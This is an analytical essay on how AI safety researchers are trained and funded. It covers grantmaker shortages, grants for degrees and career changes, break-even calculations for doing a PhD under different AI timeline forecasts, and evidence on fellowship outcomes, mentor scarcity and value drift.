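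A credential misleads when it shows an ability the project doesn't need. The physicist's PhD is reasonable evidence that she can learn difficult mathematics and finish a long piece of work, and both would help her in six months of study. It is much weaker evidence that she would choose good questions in interpretability, however famous her department. Someone who has run a large government programme may be an excellent choice to lead an organisation but poorly suited to doing research alone.

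Grantmakers' main alternative to credentials is to ask people they know. Before its open round, the EA Meta Fund had found all its grantees through its managers' personal network. A former colleague knows whether an applicant finishes projects, takes criticism and admits mistakes, traits that are hard to see in a transcript. But friends are biased, and personal references don't help applicants who know nobody at the fund.

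Linch thought that grantmakers in such a small community couldn't avoid conflicts of interest, because the person who knows an applicant best is often the one best able to judge their work. If that person always withdraws, the others decide with less information or spend longer catching up. He thought grantmakers usually withdrew from decisions about a romantic partner, very probably about an employer or housemate, and probably about a close friend. In other cases, they disclosed the connection and took part.

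Personal contacts also help people write better applications. When Alfrink returned to the subject in 2021, the EA Meta Fund had recently rejected his application without giving a reason. He suspected that people close to grantmakers did well because they could find out what grantmakers wanted. A degree can't give applicants that information, but it can help people outside the network get their applications taken seriously. An unknown applicant is probably best served by a relevant credential and a piece of work that the funder can show to an expert.

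### The number of grantmakers in 2026

The shortage Alfrink described is now much better documented in AI safety, mostly by people trying to hire. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimated in March that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time grantmakers were investigating and recommending AI safety grants worldwide. He had just left Coefficient Giving after two and a half years, and called this a low-confidence estimate that took him 20 minutes. Including managers, advisers and people in related jobs raised it to perhaps 70 to 90. He expected them to direct more than $1 billion in 2026, or at least $17 million to $33 million per full-time grantmaker.

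Hazell regularly saw proposals that might have met Coefficient's standard get rejected or wait too long because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* reports that other major funders have the same problem, and estimates that the field needs dozens more grantmakers. Longview Philanthropy grew from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and Coefficient's technical AI safety team tripled over the same period, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026).

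In May, Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving (posting as lukeprog) appealed for applicants for grantmaking jobs in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026). He expected Coefficient to direct about $1 billion to AI work in 2026, and a new grantmaker to move more than $30 million in their first year. His staff were increasingly deciding what the field lacked and then looking for someone to start it, which takes much more time per dollar than choosing among applications. They had closed one of their open calls for proposals to make time for this.

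Some readers doubted that the shortage was real. The writer Scott Alexander pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another AI safety funder, temporarily hires people, sometimes including him, to direct millions of dollars after a month or two of investigation. He couldn't see how this could work well while Coefficient couldn't find enough staff. Lukeprog replied that his team would spend most of its new staff time on strategy and finding founders. He added that even a good organisation might be waiting because nobody had time to review its latest request.

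Marcus Abramovitch calculated that there were only about 28 AI safety workers for every grantmaker, and that many of them worked for companies or governments and needed no grant. A Coefficient grantmaker answered that he should count the people who would work in AI safety if someone paid them. That comparison is fairer, but nobody knows how many such people there are.

Another reader asked why Coefficient didn't investigate less thoroughly instead of hiring more people. Hazell answered that, as far as he could tell, AI safety funders were already investigating less rigorously than a year earlier. Unless they have become better at judging quickly, they are probably relying more on credentials and contacts.

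Credentials may also affect who becomes a grantmaker. Lukeprog wrote that generalist jobs often suited people straight out of university, and named four colleagues his team had hired early in their careers. A commenter replied that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford, though this doesn't show that Coefficient requires a degree from either.

### Grants for degrees and career changes

People seeking funding for outside training now have two main places to apply within the EA community, and the two disagree about funding degrees. Coefficient Giving will consider funding a master's, a PhD, law school, an unpaid think-tank internship or a period of independent study. BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants* pay for people to move full-time into AI safety or biosecurity, but generally don't cover master's degrees or PhDs, because BlueDot thinks most people have a more direct route. The table gives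 Coefficient's terms as of July 2026 and BlueDot's as of November.

| | Coefficient Giving | BlueDot |
|---|---|---|
| Master's or PhD | Yes | Only in exceptional cases |
| Amount | No stated range | $20,000–$200,000 |
| Time to decide | Usually within six weeks | About two weeks |
| Main evidence | CV, transcripts, two short statements | Recent achievements, work samples, milestones |
| Where applicants can live | Any country | Not in 23 countries, including India and China |

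In May 2026, Coefficient announced that BlueDot would spend several weeks helping it evaluate applications to its programme, though Coefficient would still make the final decisions. BlueDot's staff may therefore have assessed requests to fund degrees that BlueDot itself would rarely pay for.

Coefficient wants to fund only students for whom its money would make a difference, so it may turn down a promising student who already has a full scholarship. It may still help if the student's existing funding comes with heavy teaching duties or limits on research. Students can apply to Coefficient before they know which universities will admit them, so it can't always wait for a university's judgement, although an applicant who gets no offers won't need tuition funding.

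A Coefficient grant helped Alexandra Souly leave a software job at Microsoft and take a master's in machine learning at University College London. She then worked on safety research at Berkeley and joined the UK's AI Security Institute. Her career shows that a funded degree can lead to AI safety work, but Coefficient chose which grantees to profile and doesn't say how many others have left the field.

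After making an award, Coefficient Giving mainly tracks the recipient's time and other income. Under its *Educational Scholarship Guidelines*, a student who leaves a degree early normally returns the money for the remaining months, as far as the university allows. Similarly, someone with $30,000 for six months of independent study who takes a half-time job for the last two months must either continue the study for an extra month or return $5,000.

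BlueDot supervises more closely, with weekly written updates and regular conversations about whether to change or narrow the plan. Alfrink similarly proposed in 2021 that funders be generous with a first grant but keep it short, talk to the recipient after each period, and stop paying once they no longer believed in the project. He had learned the value of this from a funder who spoke to him for about an hour a month and eventually withdrew, which helped him decide to close his organisation.

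A small first grant can also serve as some of the trial period that grantmaking usually lacks. By November 2026, according to BlueDot's *Grants*, the organisation had awarded $4.3 million in 1,359 "rapid grants" of up to $20,000, an average of about $3,200. Its 84 career transition grants averaged about $63,000. The physicist could ask for a few thousand dollars to replicate an interpretability paper, then include the result in an application for six months' support. A grantmaker who couldn't judge the replication could send it to someone who could.

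## Whether long training pays if AI progress is fast

A PhD takes three to seven years, and most of its benefit comes afterwards. If, before the student finishes, AI systems take over research or companies and governments make the decisions that safety research might have influenced, the student will have given up useful work for training that came too late to be of much use.

Gleave and colleagues accepted in 2024 that fast AI progress could make a PhD a bad choice. Becoming a research lead took about five years, so a PhD looked unattractive to anyone who expected transformative AI (AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) within that time. It looked much better to someone who expected transformative AI in ten years, because a new lead would still have about five years to contribute.

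A commenter objected that people confuse AI arriving in ten years with AI arriving within ten years. Someone who thinks AI has a 50% chance of arriving within ten years must allow that it could arrive next year. Another commenter replied that research doesn't have to be useful in every possible future. If a PhD made someone's research three times as good, it might be worth doing even if it halved the time they had left for research. Both points are right, and a simple calculation shows how much better the research would have to be to make up for the lost time.

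### A break-even calculation

Suppose someone could do one unit of useful research a year, starting today. If they trained for *T* years, they would do a fraction *p* of that during training and *k* units a year afterwards. Suppose also that there is a constant risk, *h*, that human research stops mattering, and that their career is long enough for retirement to make little difference.

Training reduces output by 1 − *p* units in each year of study in which research still matters, and raises it by *k* − 1 units in each such year afterwards. If *h* is 0.1, research will matter for another ten years on average. About 3.9 of those years fall within a five-year PhD and 6.1 come after it. If *p* is 0.4, the PhD reduces output by 0.6 × 3.9, or about 2.4 units. To make that up, the graduate must produce an extra 0.39 units in each of the 6.1 later years, so *k* must be at least 1.39.

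The chance that research still matters when training ends is e^(−*hT*), which gives the general formula:

*k* = *p* + (1 − *p*)e^(*hT*)

The table uses a five-year PhD and a *p* of 0.4, both invented. The rate *h* is continuous, so an *h* of 0.3 means a 26 per cent chance in any one year.

| Risk, *h* | Median time until research stops mattering | Chance that it stops before the PhD ends | Break-even *k* |
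|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.05 | 14 years | 22% | 1.17 |
| 0.1 | 7 years | 39% | 1.39 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 years | 78% | 3.1 |

A PhD that tripled someone's output would therefore be well worth doing in the first two cases but not quite worth it in the third.

Gleave's five-year threshold needs care because the formula gives different results for a known arrival date and a median estimate. If a student knew that transformative AI would arrive in exactly five years, a five-year PhD would be a pure loss. If five years is only the median, transformative AI has an even chance of arriving later, perhaps decades later, and the break-even *k* is 1.6.

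Alex Lawsen, then an adviser at 80,000 Hours, did a simpler version of this calculation in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn’t depend much on timelines* (2023). He used the prediction website Metaculus's forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Taken literally, the forecast implied that delaying a career by six years would leave it with 45 per cent of its value, so the delay would have to make the person about 2.2 times as useful to make up for the loss. But Lawsen called it badly wrong to assume that a student produces nothing for six years, because a PhD is more like an entry-level research job. If the student works at 40 per cent of the normal rate, the improvement needed falls to 1.7 times.

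### What the calculation leaves out

The formula assumes that someone who skips the PhD never improves, but people also learn at work. If this person would reach 1.5 units a year after five years in a job, at an *h* of 0.1 the PhD has to bring them to 1.89 units a year, and the extra 0.39 must come from the degree itself.

It also counts research as equally valuable whenever it is done. A commenter on Lawsen's post thought this seriously understated the urgency, because some research has to happen in sequence, so 100 people working for one year can't achieve nearly as much as ten people working for ten. The commenter also estimated that when a field is growing by 10 to 20 per cent a year, work on building it up is worth 10 to 20 per cent more if done a year earlier. Adding a 10 per cent yearly loss of value to an *h* of 0.1 raises the break-even *k* from 1.39 to about 2. Lawsen replied that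 some effects make later work more valuable. People who work shortly before AGI will have a better idea of what it looks like, and research leads may become more useful as more junior people join and need direction.

The risk is also unlikely to stay constant. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, said that companies could probably keep increasing computing power at the current rate until about 2028, and more slowly until about 2032. If they haven't automated AI research by then, progress might level off for some time. Suppose *h* is 0.2 during a five-year PhD and 0.05 afterwards. There is a 63 per cent chance that the student never gets to use the training, but the break-even *k* is only 1.26, because a graduate who does use it can expect to do so for a long time. If *h* stayed at 0.2, the break-even *k* would be 2.03.

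Part of *k* comes from the credential. Employers may value a degree less in 2032 than they do today, particularly if AI makes it easy to produce a publishable paper. This would matter more to people who want the degree for the title rather than the training.

### How soon forecasters expect it

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, is among the best-known forecasters who expect fast progress. One of its milestones is the Automated Coder, reached when the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. According to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

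In August 2026 the AI Futures Project said its timelines had shortened slightly again, and added a new forecasting method. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, and that the extra speed was doubling every five months. He guessed that companies would reach the milestone when AI made coding 20 times as fast. The extra speed would have to grow from 1 to 19 times the unaided speed. That takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which points to spring 2028.

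The starting figure is very uncertain. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, had found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though it thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff had put their own speed-up at about 4 times in April. Starting from 1.04 would delay the milestone by only about two years, to spring 2030, if the extra speed still doubled every five months. Two other methods, based on AI companies' revenue and on the length of the tasks AI can complete, gave similar dates. But the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, and they acknowledged that their existing views might have unconsciously biased them.

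Their colleague Brendan Halstead gave a 60 per cent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80 per cent by January 2035. All the group's August forecasts assume that progress goes as fast as technically possible, so a government slowdown would make the dates later. An Automated Coder also wouldn't end human research. The group has a separate, later milestone for AI that is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. *Reflections on AI Timelines* (2026) gives Kokotajlo's April median for superintelligence, a still later milestone, as 2030.

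Other experts expect a much longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May. It defines AGI as a commercial system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. If that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, gave a median of 2047.

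This definition is so demanding that AI could take over most AI research years before meeting it. The panel also seems to have underestimated recent progress. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with an 80 per cent success rate. METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model before the survey closed. This is a reason to expect automated coding sooner than the panel did, but it is weaker evidence about AI in other professions.

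The Metaculus median forecast for AGI falls between the two groups. Ryan Kidd of MATS cited it as mid-2033 on The Cognitive Revolution in early 2026, along with a 20 per cent chance by 2028. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* warns that people who forecast on Metaculus are unusually interested in AI. It adds that the site's definition of AGI includes robotics but leaves out working independently on long tasks, so a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

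The next table gives rough values of *h* based on these forecasts, again for a five-year PhD with a *p* of 0.4. The values assume that useful human research ends when the forecast event happens, which is probably too pessimistic, especially for the last row.

| Event and forecast | Approximate *h* | Break-even *k* |
|---|---:|---:|
| Most of the expert panel agrees that AGI exists: about 40% by 2050 | 0.02 | 1.06 |
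| AGI on Metaculus: median mid-2033 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| Superintelligence: Kokotajlo's median of 2030 | 0.17 | 1.8 |
| Automated Coder: Halstead's 60% by January 2030 | 0.27 | 2.7 |

Someone who can't choose between these forecasts is better off comparing the results under each than averaging the risks. Suppose a PhD would double a student's output, and *h* is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.3. The PhD then adds almost 13 units of research if progress is slow and loses about 0.8 if it is fast. It is therefore the better choice unless a unit of research is worth at least 16 times or so as much in the fast future as in the slow one.

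That conclusion depends heavily on research keeping its value. If its value also falls by 10 per cent a year, the gain in the slow future shrinks to about 1 unit, barely more than the loss in the fast one. So two people who agree about when AGI will arrive can reasonably disagree about doing a PhD if one thinks early work matters much more. The commenter who stressed urgency suggested that if short, medium and long waits for AGI were equally likely, perhaps 70 per cent of the community's effort should go to preparing for the short one.

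### The research that AI already does

At AI companies, AI has so far taken over more of the programming than of any other part of research. In September 2025, a selected group of Anthropic's heaviest users of its coding tool estimated a median speed-up of 1.25 times. The later figure of 4 times came from a different survey and a stronger model. Both figures are people's estimates of their own speed, and METR's much lower result is a reason not to take them literally. Still, growing enthusiasm probably doesn't explain all of such a large rise.

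In a May 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours with Qureshi (2026), Todd said that researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI found that their tools were working more and more independently. He thought AI was very good at software tasks lasting several hours but still a long way from doing most jobs. Forecasters he trusted put the chance that AI would start to automate AI research that year at about 10 per cent, and Anthropic's Jack Clark put the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent. Anthropic would profit from full automation, but Clark also sees more of the company's work than outside forecasters can.

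Kidd expects management to matter more as AI takes over programming. If he is right, experienced people should benefit. But he also sees an advantage for beginners, because the tools are so new that hardly anyone has much more experience with them than they do.

Automating programming seems bad for people who plan to spend years as research contributors, and better for future research leads. Todd explained that automating part of a job often raises demand for the people who do the rest. Radiologists, for example, spend only about a third of their time analysing images, and there are more of them now than before AI could do this. If AI writes the code, research will depend more on the people who decide which experiments to run, and a good PhD teaches students to judge ideas.

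AI may soon learn to judge ideas too. According to Halstead, preliminary results from P-Zero Research suggested that Anthropic's Opus 5 judged ideas as well as human experts, at least on tasks whose answers the testers could check. Such tasks are easier to set than the choice of a research agenda whose value may not be clear for years, so the results are far from proving that AI can replace a research lead. But they weaken the case for a five-year PhD more than any result about coding does.

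The AI Futures Project's forecasters also guessed that the best researchers' judgement was about four times as valuable as a median researcher's. If so, a PhD that raised someone's judgement from the median to the top of the field would be worth doing even at an *h* of 0.3. Few PhDs do that much, and one that took a student only halfway would probably not be worth doing at that *h*.

AI could make training faster, since a student who can test an idea in one month instead of six will find out sooner which ideas fail. But students who leave all the details to AI may finish more experiments and learn less from each.

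### Whether to apply, start or leave

Researchers and advisers still disagree about whether to start a PhD. In 2026, Kidd still recommended one to many people while planning around a median AI timeline of 2033. In *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD*, Wehner argued that anyone who mainly wants skills or credibility should consider direct work instead, especially if they think AI may advance quickly.

Applying commits a person to very little. Someone who applies in December 2026 for a five-year PhD would normally finish in 2032, but can still turn the place down in 2027 if it becomes clear that AI is advancing very fast. Bilal Chughtai writes in *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* that he was very unsure when he applied. He got a few good offers and became much keener on a PhD over the following year, though he said he might still not do it. He recommends that applicants who get an offer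 tell the adviser openly that they might not do the PhD.

Students can also start training and leave if circumstances change. Lawsen pointed out that leaving a PhD is easier than getting into one. But he also warned that the reason to leave may become clear too late, because someone who shortens their forecast only when AGI arrives has no time left to do anything else. Setting a review date, as Wehner did, is safer than waiting for a clear signal.

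At an *h* of 0.3, a new student needs a *k* of 3.1, but one with two years left needs only 1.5, because most of the training is already done. This assumes that a student who leaves would go back to producing one unit a year. If three years of training have already raised that output to 1.5, finishing makes sense only if it would raise it to about 2.4. A student who has learned most of what the adviser can teach therefore has a much stronger reason to leave than one who has spent three years on courses and is about to start research.

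People who expect fast progress benefit most from finding a supervisor who will let them work on safety from the start. If that raises *p* from 0.4 to 0.8, the break-even *k* at an *h* of 0.3 falls from 3.1 to 1.7. Lawsen gave the example of Collin Burns, who published a notable paper in the second year of his PhD. A PhD student with a good supervisor may produce at least as much as they would working alone on a short grant. American PhDs usually begin with coursework, so a European one may better suit a student who expects fast progress.

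Shorter training is the other way to reduce the risk. Todd calculated that someone who spends a year becoming 20 per cent more productive makes up the lost time in four or five years. He advised people to plan over at least five or ten years, because their most useful years could include those after AGI arrives.

Suppose a one-year programme would raise a person's output to 1.3 units, a five-year PhD would raise it to 2, and *p* is 0.4 for both. The PhD is better if *h* is 0.1, and the short programme is better if *h* is 0.3. The two options are about equal when *h* is 0.14, which corresponds to a median of about five years. People with much longer forecasts than that can choose mainly by how well each option suits them, as Lawsen recommended. He also thought it was a mistake for people to start a PhD without checking whether they could already get the job they wanted.

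## Effects on the supply of researchers as a whole

When a student chooses a PhD over a fellowship, the fellowship's mentor will spend those months on somebody else. The student doesn't need to consider who that is, but a funder who wants more good AI safety research does. The field gains most from training that produces many good researchers while taking little of its senior people's time.

### Many fellows and few mentors

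In 2021 Aird complained that EA had too few training places, but it has far more now. Weronika Żurek, in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish technical research fellowships in 2026, though she gives no source for the figure. Her best guess is that several hundred more will finish one of 15 to 20 policy and governance fellowships.

Żurek also reports, from her own then-unpublished research, that many technical fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants. Rates at individual programmes are similarly low but vary considerably. Pivotal, a research fellowship, usually accepts about 3 per cent. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* reports that a three-month programme in Cape Town took ten fellows, or about one applicant in 100. For summer 2026, MATS made offers to about 120 of some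 2,200 applicants, or 5.5 per cent. If every programme accepted 3 per cent, 2,250 places would mean 75,000 applications. Some large programmes are probably easier to get into, and many people probably apply to several.

Selection takes up applicants' time as well as the programmes'. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) reports that its writer spent 22 hours applying to MATS. If each of the roughly 600 people who reached the last stage in summer 2026 had spent that long, their applications would have taken 13,200 hours in total, more than six years of full-time work for one person.

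Żurek found that many fellowships admit fewer people than they have room for, despite the number of applicants. For governance fellowships, this finding again rests on her unpublished research, and she thinks some programmes may struggle to find applicants who meet their basic requirements. She had worked in AI safety for only four months when she wrote, and warned that much of her information came from MATS and a few grantmakers.

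Ryan Kidd of MATS wrote in 2026 that strong mentors seemed to be much rarer than strong fellows. MATS doesn't pay its mentors, and about 100 of them take on about 120 fellows in each round. At that ratio, 2,250 fellows would need almost 1,900 mentor places a year. Programmes can manage with fewer mentors if each takes more fellows, but each fellow then gets less from their mentor. Past fellows told MATS in 2024 that the less helpful mentors generally had very little time or little mentoring experience.

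In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They told him that a senior researcher can guide only a few juniors before the guidance gets worse. Because senior researchers are scarce, an organisation with money for ten more juniors may have nobody to train them, so it hires people who can already work alone. Beginners who would have become independent after a year of supervision don't get that supervision, and presumably fewer become the senior researchers the field lacks.

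AI may be making this worse. Teichman's interviewees said that experienced engineers notice when an AI tool has written badly designed code, while junior ones tend to accept it. They expected demand for juniors who mainly carry out technical work to fall within two to five years. If they are right, the field is training record numbers of beginners shortly before it will need fewer of them. Teichman presented his findings as impressions from interviews, few of which were about governance.

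Good research managers could relieve some of the pressure on mentors. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) lists research management among the field's substantial bottlenecks and says managers often don't need to be great researchers. Project managers and executive coaches can do the job well if they know something about AI safety, and ordinary companies train plenty of both. They can keep a project on schedule and notice when a fellow is stuck, but a researcher still has to judge whether the fellow's idea is good.

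### What happens to the fellows

MATS has published more about its alumni than most programmes have. In 2024 it surveyed people from its first four rounds, and 72 of them replied, a response rate of 46 per cent. Of these, 49 per cent were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and another 29 per cent were researching it independently. Together they make up 78 per cent of respondents, or 56 of the roughly 157 people surveyed. The share of everyone surveyed who were still in the field could therefore be anywhere from 36 per cent, if none of those who did not reply were, to 90 per cent, if all of them were.

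MATS gives a figure close to this, about 80 per cent, for all its alumni, and says that around 10 per cent have helped to found organisations or companies. The overall figure was similar in Chris Clay's dataset of more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships, but Clay produced it quickly, partly with AI tools, and decided by eye who counted as working in AI safety. Anthropic says that over 35 per cent of the people in its fellowship later joined the company to work on safety full-time.

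None of these figures measures how many fellows would have found such work anyway. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), Laura Thomas-Walters checked what 17 programmes, including MATS, ARENA, BlueDot and Horizon, had published. None had published a comparison with similar people who didn't take part, and only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their results. AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, was the only one to have commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. Kidd replied that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS in detail but had never made the results public.

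Thomas-Walters pointed out that 30 per cent of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without pay. She thought people that keen would probably have entered the field without help, so MATS might be measuring how well it chooses people. Her suspicion is reasonable, though a keen person without a mentor may take much longer to become useful. Kidd said that speed was the point. In the 2024 survey, 10 per cent of alumni thought MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14 per cent by one to six months.

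A later MATS survey, from 2025, asked alumni how the programme had helped them. In an analysis of the 123 replies, 32 people mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV and 21 a mentor's reference. The last two answers fit Kidd's account of the credibility that MATS gives its fellows. The employment figures in the same analysis are unreliable, because its table and summary disagree and successful alumni were more likely to reply.

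### Mentor time, money and places

Aird's argument that outside training saves senior researchers' time is stronger now that many more beginners want those researchers' help. Gleave's weekly meetings would give a PhD student more than 200 hours with an adviser over five years, while an hour a week during the 12 weeks of MATS comes to 12 hours. Giving 2,250 fellows 200 hours each would take 450,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for 225 senior people. The field cannot provide this much advising, but universities already employ people whose job includes it.

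How much of safety mentors' time a PhD saves depends on the adviser. A professor who works on AI safety is one of the scarce mentors, and a PhD student will use far more of that professor's time than a fellow would. A student saves the most mentor time by working under a good machine-learning professor with no special interest in safety, but will also learn the least about which safety problems matter and may need help from the same busy mentors later.

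Outside training can also save EA donors money. MATS gives each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, plus housing, meals and travel, and a university that supports a student for five years will spend much more. Saving money matters less than saving mentors' time, because the field has found it easier to raise money than to find mentors. There is also no saving when EA donors pay for the degree, as they sometimes do, or for a placement like Horizon's.

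The effect on who else gets a place may be larger than either saving. Wehner noted that a safety-minded student who takes a doctoral place may displace someone with no interest in safety, and leave a fellowship free for another applicant who wants to work on it. If that applicant is nearly as good, the field has two people in training instead of one.

Some evidence suggests that the next applicant in line is often nearly as good as the one accepted. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who rated 60 junior AI safety researchers early on and again later. The average rating hardly moved, but individual ratings changed a lot, with a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. The two who did best had started as "somewhat above average" and "below average". With errors of that size, the order of applicants close to the cut-off is mostly luck.

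The gain is likely to be smaller for two reasons. First, some programmes set a fixed standard and leave places empty if too few people meet it, so a fellow who goes elsewhere may not be replaced. Second, someone who selects participants for ML4Good, a training camp, told Thomas-Walters that the top three in a group of 15 often achieve more than the other 12 combined. Losing one of those three to a university would reduce the programme's impact far more than losing the lowest-ranked participant.

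Thomas-Walters argues that placing a trainee in a job makes the field grow only if the trainee wouldn't otherwise have got there and the employer couldn't have hired somebody equally good. If either condition fails, the programme "has moved a person around". Someone who finishes a PhD and takes a job that an equally good former fellow would have got adds nothing to the field by doing so. A PhD adds most when it produces the kind of person employers can't find, which at present means someone senior.

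### Methods and criticism from outside

People who train elsewhere can bring methods that nobody in the field was using. For example, Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, suggested regression discontinuity, a standard technique that compares people just above a cut-off with people just below it. Every programme she checked already has the necessary records, because it turns away most of its applicants and keeps their scores and contact details. Readers who worked in global health were astonished that nobody had made even a simple comparison.

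Żurek got a similar reply when she wrote that almost no one outside AI safety had experience of building a field. A reader answered that the environmental, labour and civil-rights movements had been doing it for decades, and that the Sierra Club alone had a chapter in every American state. Żurek said she had meant that such people were hard to find, since no community or job title brings them together. This is fair, but anyone who searches only within the AI safety community will find even fewer.

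The broadest argument for outside judgement came in 2023 from a doctoral student in AI safety at the Future of Humanity Institute. He had heard that teams at Amazon don't have to use the tools other teams build for them, and that the builders try to make tools good enough to sell to other companies, so customers judge the quality. He thought EA should also let outsiders judge its work, and should accept their answer to any practical question that many of them were trying hard to answer. For hiring, that answer is to choose people with experience, and for research it is peer review, in which independent experts examine a paper before a journal or conference accepts it.

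He described how a community without such review can come to believe something false. Someone writes a blog post to make a claim seem plausible. Readers agree the claim is worth looking into, and hear so many others say so that they begin to think it is probably true. Researchers then start projects that assume it. In his view, forum comments don't prevent this, because the commenters may not be experts and the author can publish the post regardless of their objections. His example was the belief that an advanced AI trained to imitate people would probably kill everyone. He thought this was wrong, and said that nobody had defended it in a peer-reviewed paper.

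He also complained that the community had ignored a peer-reviewed paper of his, which contained a proof that a certain kind of AI agent would not aim to kill everyone if one of its settings was high enough. A reader who had put another of his papers on a syllabus replied that the proof needed strong assumptions about how the agent worked. The reader thought this was a typical academic failing, since researchers often choose assumptions that make a proof possible but the result less relevant. The student said that the reader had misdescribed one of his assumptions, and that people should ask whether the practical difficulties could be overcome. Someone else observed that most work relies on equally strong assumptions without stating them.

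Both sides have a point. An outside expert can tell whether a proof is valid or an experiment supports its conclusion, but may have no idea whether the result would make advanced AI safer, and the student's argument gives little reason to trust outsiders on that. His argument also supports outside review more than outside training, since people who trained within EA can submit papers too. In the 2024 MATS survey, the most common type of publication was a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. By 2026, MATS fellows had helped to write more than 150 papers, with over 7,400 citations. Unlike most PhD students, however, fellows can choose whether to submit their work to outside reviewers.

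Hiring can also make the field insular. Teichman found that employers most trusted their own experience of working with a candidate, or a recommendation from a colleague they knew. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references, because "every professor says their students are brilliant". At MATS, mentors choose the fellows, and their recommendations then help the fellows get jobs. Each choice is sensible for an employer with no time to train people, but together they favour people whom established researchers already know or find easy to judge, and who are less likely to bring in criticism the field hasn't heard.

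### Value drift and other losses

Aird's main worry about outside training was value drift. Joey Savoie's *Empirical data on value drift* (2018) used the term for people becoming less motivated to do altruistic things, and excluded those who only changed the cause they worked on or how they tried to help.

Savoie sorted people he knew in the EA community into a 50 per cent group and a 10 per cent group, according to how much they gave. Over five years, roughly half drifted away, including many who had been very confident that they would stay altruistic. There was no single reason, but life changes such as starting work, moving city, marrying or having children played a large part for many.

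Other surveys suggest lower rates. *More empirical data on 'value drift'* compiles several of them and finds that the people most involved in EA were less likely to drop out. A forum reader pooled the surveys with known sample sizes and estimated that 23 per cent of people leave within five years, with a 90 per cent interval from 5 to 41 per cent. The range is wide partly because the groups were small and differed from one another. If 20 people left a hypothetical group of 40, for example, the underlying rate could easily be anything from 35 to 65 per cent.

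These surveys mostly count people who stopped taking part in the EA community, whether or not their values changed. As a forum user wrote in *The community's conception of value drifting is sometimes*, someone can keep the values without being involved, though involvement probably helps many people to keep them. A biologist who stops attending EA events when she goes to work on vaccines for a government would look like a dropout, even if she had always planned to do that work.

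The surveys also did not compare people who trained inside EA with people who trained outside it. Even such a comparison could easily mislead if more committed people were more likely to train inside EA. Suppose 100 people are very committed and 100 are only fairly interested, and that 10 per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second will lose interest wherever they train. If 80 of the committed people and 20 of the others train inside EA, and the rest train outside it, 16 per cent of those inside and 34 per cent of those outside will lose interest. Training outside EA would appear to roughly double the risk, even though it has no effect in this example.

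Training outside effective altruism plausibly has some effect on researchers' aims. People tend to pick up the aims of those they work with, and a doctoral student surrounded by others who want to publish at leading conferences will probably come to want that too. But the size of the effect is unknown, and a weekly meeting with friends who work on AI or existential risk might prevent much of it.

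Researchers can change topics without changing their values. One MATS graduate had become a postdoctoral researcher on topics unrelated to AI alignment, and thought about alignment in their spare time. Academic jobs encourage this because new researchers need papers that reviewers and hiring committees will like. Someone who spends half their working week on such papers adds the equivalent of one half-time researcher to the field.

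Others go to work on making AI more capable, though so do some people who trained in-house. In the 2024 survey, one MATS respondent in 72 was doing so. Clay estimated that about 30 of the people in his data, or 4.5 per cent, worked at leading AI companies but not on their safety teams. The same companies recruit machine-learning PhD students, who often have fewer friends who would object, so their rate may well be higher, but nobody has published a comparable figure.

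### An invented comparison

These gains and losses can be put into one simple calculation. Let *r* be the chance that a trainee ends up working in the field, and *q* the amount of useful research they then do, compared with a typical former fellow. From the field's point of view, outside training is better if

*r*<sub>out</sub> × *q*<sub>out</sub> + the value of the mentor time saved > *r*<sub>in</sub> × *q*<sub>in</sub>

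The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 80 per cent of people who train in-house end up in the field, so *r*<sub>in</sub> is 0.8, and *q*<sub>in</sub> is 1. People who train outside do slightly better research if they come back, so *q*<sub>out</sub> is 1.1. The mentor time saved is worth 0.2, meaning the mentor uses it to produce a fifth as much as a typical former fellow would, perhaps by training the next applicant.

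| Case | Outside | In-house |
|---|---:|---:|
| 60% of those who train outside end up in the field | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| 50% end up in the field | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 60% do, but their adviser is already a safety mentor, so no time is saved | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| 60% do, but the training is a five-year PhD and AI progress may be fast | 0.69 | 0.80 |

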